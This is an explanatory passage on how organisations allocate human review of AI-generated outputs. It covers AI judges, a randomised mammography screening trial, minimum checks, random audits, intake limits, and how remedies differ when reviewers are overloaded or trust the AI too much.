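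In simulations with these two tasks, Lin and Zhang compared their policy with three simpler ones that started new work whenever an AI worker was free. Sending everything through the judge made the judge's queue grow without limit once there were enough reviewers. Sending nothing through it produced few approved outputs when reviewers were scarce. The third policy screened the right share and approved as many outputs as Lin and Zhang's, but its queues kept growing at every size of review team. Only Lin and Zhang's policy, which also limited the amount of work in progress, stayed stable at every size. Adding an AI judge therefore does not remove the need to limit intake.

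The model assumes that people check everything they receive and never miss an error, which an overloaded team fails to do. Suppose instead that reviewers follow a threshold of 0.10 and can't tell one output from another. Without the judge, they would check every output and leave a remaining risk of 0.10. With the judge, the outputs that reach them have an average risk of 0.087, so they would check nothing, and slightly fewer errors would get through. This is a good outcome as long as the judge performs as expected. If it starts accepting 40% of wrong outputs instead of 20%, the risk rises to 0.16, and reviewers won't notice because they have stopped checking.

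### Fixing the amount of checking in advance

The thresholds described so far change with the length of the queue. An organisation can instead decide beforehand how much human attention each level of risk gets, and keep to that however busy it is.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women tested a rule of this kind. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. If a tenth of mammograms get the top score, the average falls from 2 readings per mammogram to 1.1, a cut of 45%. Interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload.

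The rule saved this time without missing more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists in the AI group detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance.

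The trial provides much stronger evidence than exists for any other remedy here, because it assigned women to the two groups at random and followed them to see which cancers screening had missed. It shows that an organisation can halve the human attention that most cases get, if the risk score is good and a person still looks at each one. It doesn't show that allocation by risk improves detection on its own, because the software also marked suspicious areas on the images, which may have helped radiologists find more cancers.

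The cutoff of 10 stays the same when the clinic falls behind, so if too many mammograms arrive, results come late and someone notices. If the threshold rises with the queue instead, results stay on time, but errors surface months later, if at all. A fixed rule ignores the queue even when a little flexibility would help. It did only 2% to 3% worse for the steady queue in Wang and Rachev's example, but the gap would be larger where the load varies a lot.

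The rule also sets the number of readers but not how long each one spends, so a radiologist with a long list could still hurry. A software team that copied the idea, with one reviewer for routine changes and two for risky ones, could end up with two quick approvals on a risky change instead of one. The team would also need a risk score that it had tested on its own outputs and a way to learn about the errors it missed.

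### Minimum checks and random audits

A weaker version of a fixed rule sets only a minimum. The manager lets reviewers use their judgement on most outputs but requires them to fully check certain kinds, such as payments above £10,000 or changes to login code, however long the queue is.

Such a minimum can cost more than it saves. In the earlier example, each of the ten riskiest outputs has a 0.30 risk of an error that costs £1,000. When an hour of reviewer time costs £400, the best check lasts 12 minutes. Requiring 54 minutes for each output would take about seven more hours and cause delay costing £2,800, while the extra time would prevent 1.5 errors worth £1,500. The minimum is worthwhile only if an error really costs more than about £1,850. It therefore makes most sense where reviewers underestimate the loss, for instance because it falls on a customer they never hear from. It is also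 reasonable where the manager doesn't trust the risk estimates.

If a minimum review requirement calls only for an approval, reviewers can easily meet it without checking anything. A requirement to record which source they opened or what they tested is harder to fake, but takes longer. Unless the manager adds review time, reviewers will check even fewer of the other outputs, or the queue will grow.

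Random audits of unchecked outputs help the team learn about the outputs it passes, and their unpredictability deters tampering. The formula for π* leaves out the value of this learning, so reviewers who follow the threshold would never audit outputs whose risk looks too low to justify a check. The manager therefore has to set time aside for audits. Otherwise reviewers will drop them first in a busy week, when the team most needs to know what it is letting through.

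The number of audits needed depends on how rare the errors are. If 2% of unchecked outputs are wrong, it takes about 150 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At ten minutes each, that is 25 hours. A small team may need to spread the audits over several months, so it will not spot a sudden change quickly. It can learn more from the same hours by auditing more heavily just below the threshold, where errors should be most common, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

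### Stopping intake

Minimum checks create a workload that reviewers can't reduce. Wang and Rachev conclude that once that workload exceeds reviewers' capacity, an organisation can only add reviewers or turn tasks away before they enter the system.

Hiring takes months, so the manager needs a rule for limiting work in the meantime. Suppose two reviewers each have six hours a day for review, and every high-stakes output needs a 20-minute check. Thirty such outputs a day take ten hours and leave two hours for everything else. Thirty-six take all twelve hours, and any random variation will make the queue grow. The manager could set the limit at 30 and hold further high-stakes outputs until the next day, or tell the AI agents to stop producing more.

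Counting review hours is better than counting outputs, because a limit on the number of submissions can fail when each check takes longer. If longer outputs raise the time per check to 25 minutes, 30 checks take twelve and a half hours, and a limit of 30 no longer protects reviewers from overload.

People dislike stopping intake because it makes the shortage of review capacity obvious. The team produces less than its AI tools could, and someone will point this out. But nobody would have checked the extra outputs to the standard the organisation says it requires. If that standard is higher than it needs to be, the organisation can lower it openly.

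### Which remedies suit which cause

These remedies address different causes, so the manager should first use her records to find out whether reviewers are checking fewer outputs because of load or misplaced trust.

| Remedy | If reviewers are saving time | If reviewers trust the AI too much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More reviewers or fewer arrivals | Lowers the price of their time, so they check more | Little effect |
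| Better checking tools | Lowers the threshold | Helps only if they use the tools |
| AI judge | Leaves them less to read | May make it worse, since they see fewer errors |
| Minimum checks | Protects the chosen outputs but lengthens the queue | Works if the log shows what they checked |
| Audits and planted errors, with results shown to reviewers | Shows what escapes but frees no time | Can correct their estimates of risk |
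| Warnings and training | Leaves the price of their time unchanged | May help, though evidence is discouraging |

Warnings are popular because they are cheap and quick. They can work only by changing a reviewer's estimate of risk, and a reviewer who skips checks to save time may already have an accurate estimate. In the riskier mix, an output with a 0.30 risk of error falls below the checking threshold of 0.329. A reviewer who knows that risk exactly could take a course on automation bias and still have good reason to pass the output unchecked, because the course does not change θ, κ or K.

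Training reviewers in how to check can raise κ by making each minute of checking more productive. For example, it can teach them where a particular AI system tends to go wrong or which source to open first. A course that covers only the dangers of trusting AI doesn't have this effect.

Reviewers who trust the AI too much need to see their own audit results, even if they are given more time. The results give them a specific figure to correct, which is more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

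When reviewers underestimate risk and are also short of time, the manager should free some capacity before improving the risk estimates, or at least at the same time. Better estimates will usually make reviewers want to check more outputs. If the team has no slack, the extra checks lengthen the queue and make reviewer time scarcer, so reviewers again raise the level of risk at which they check an output.
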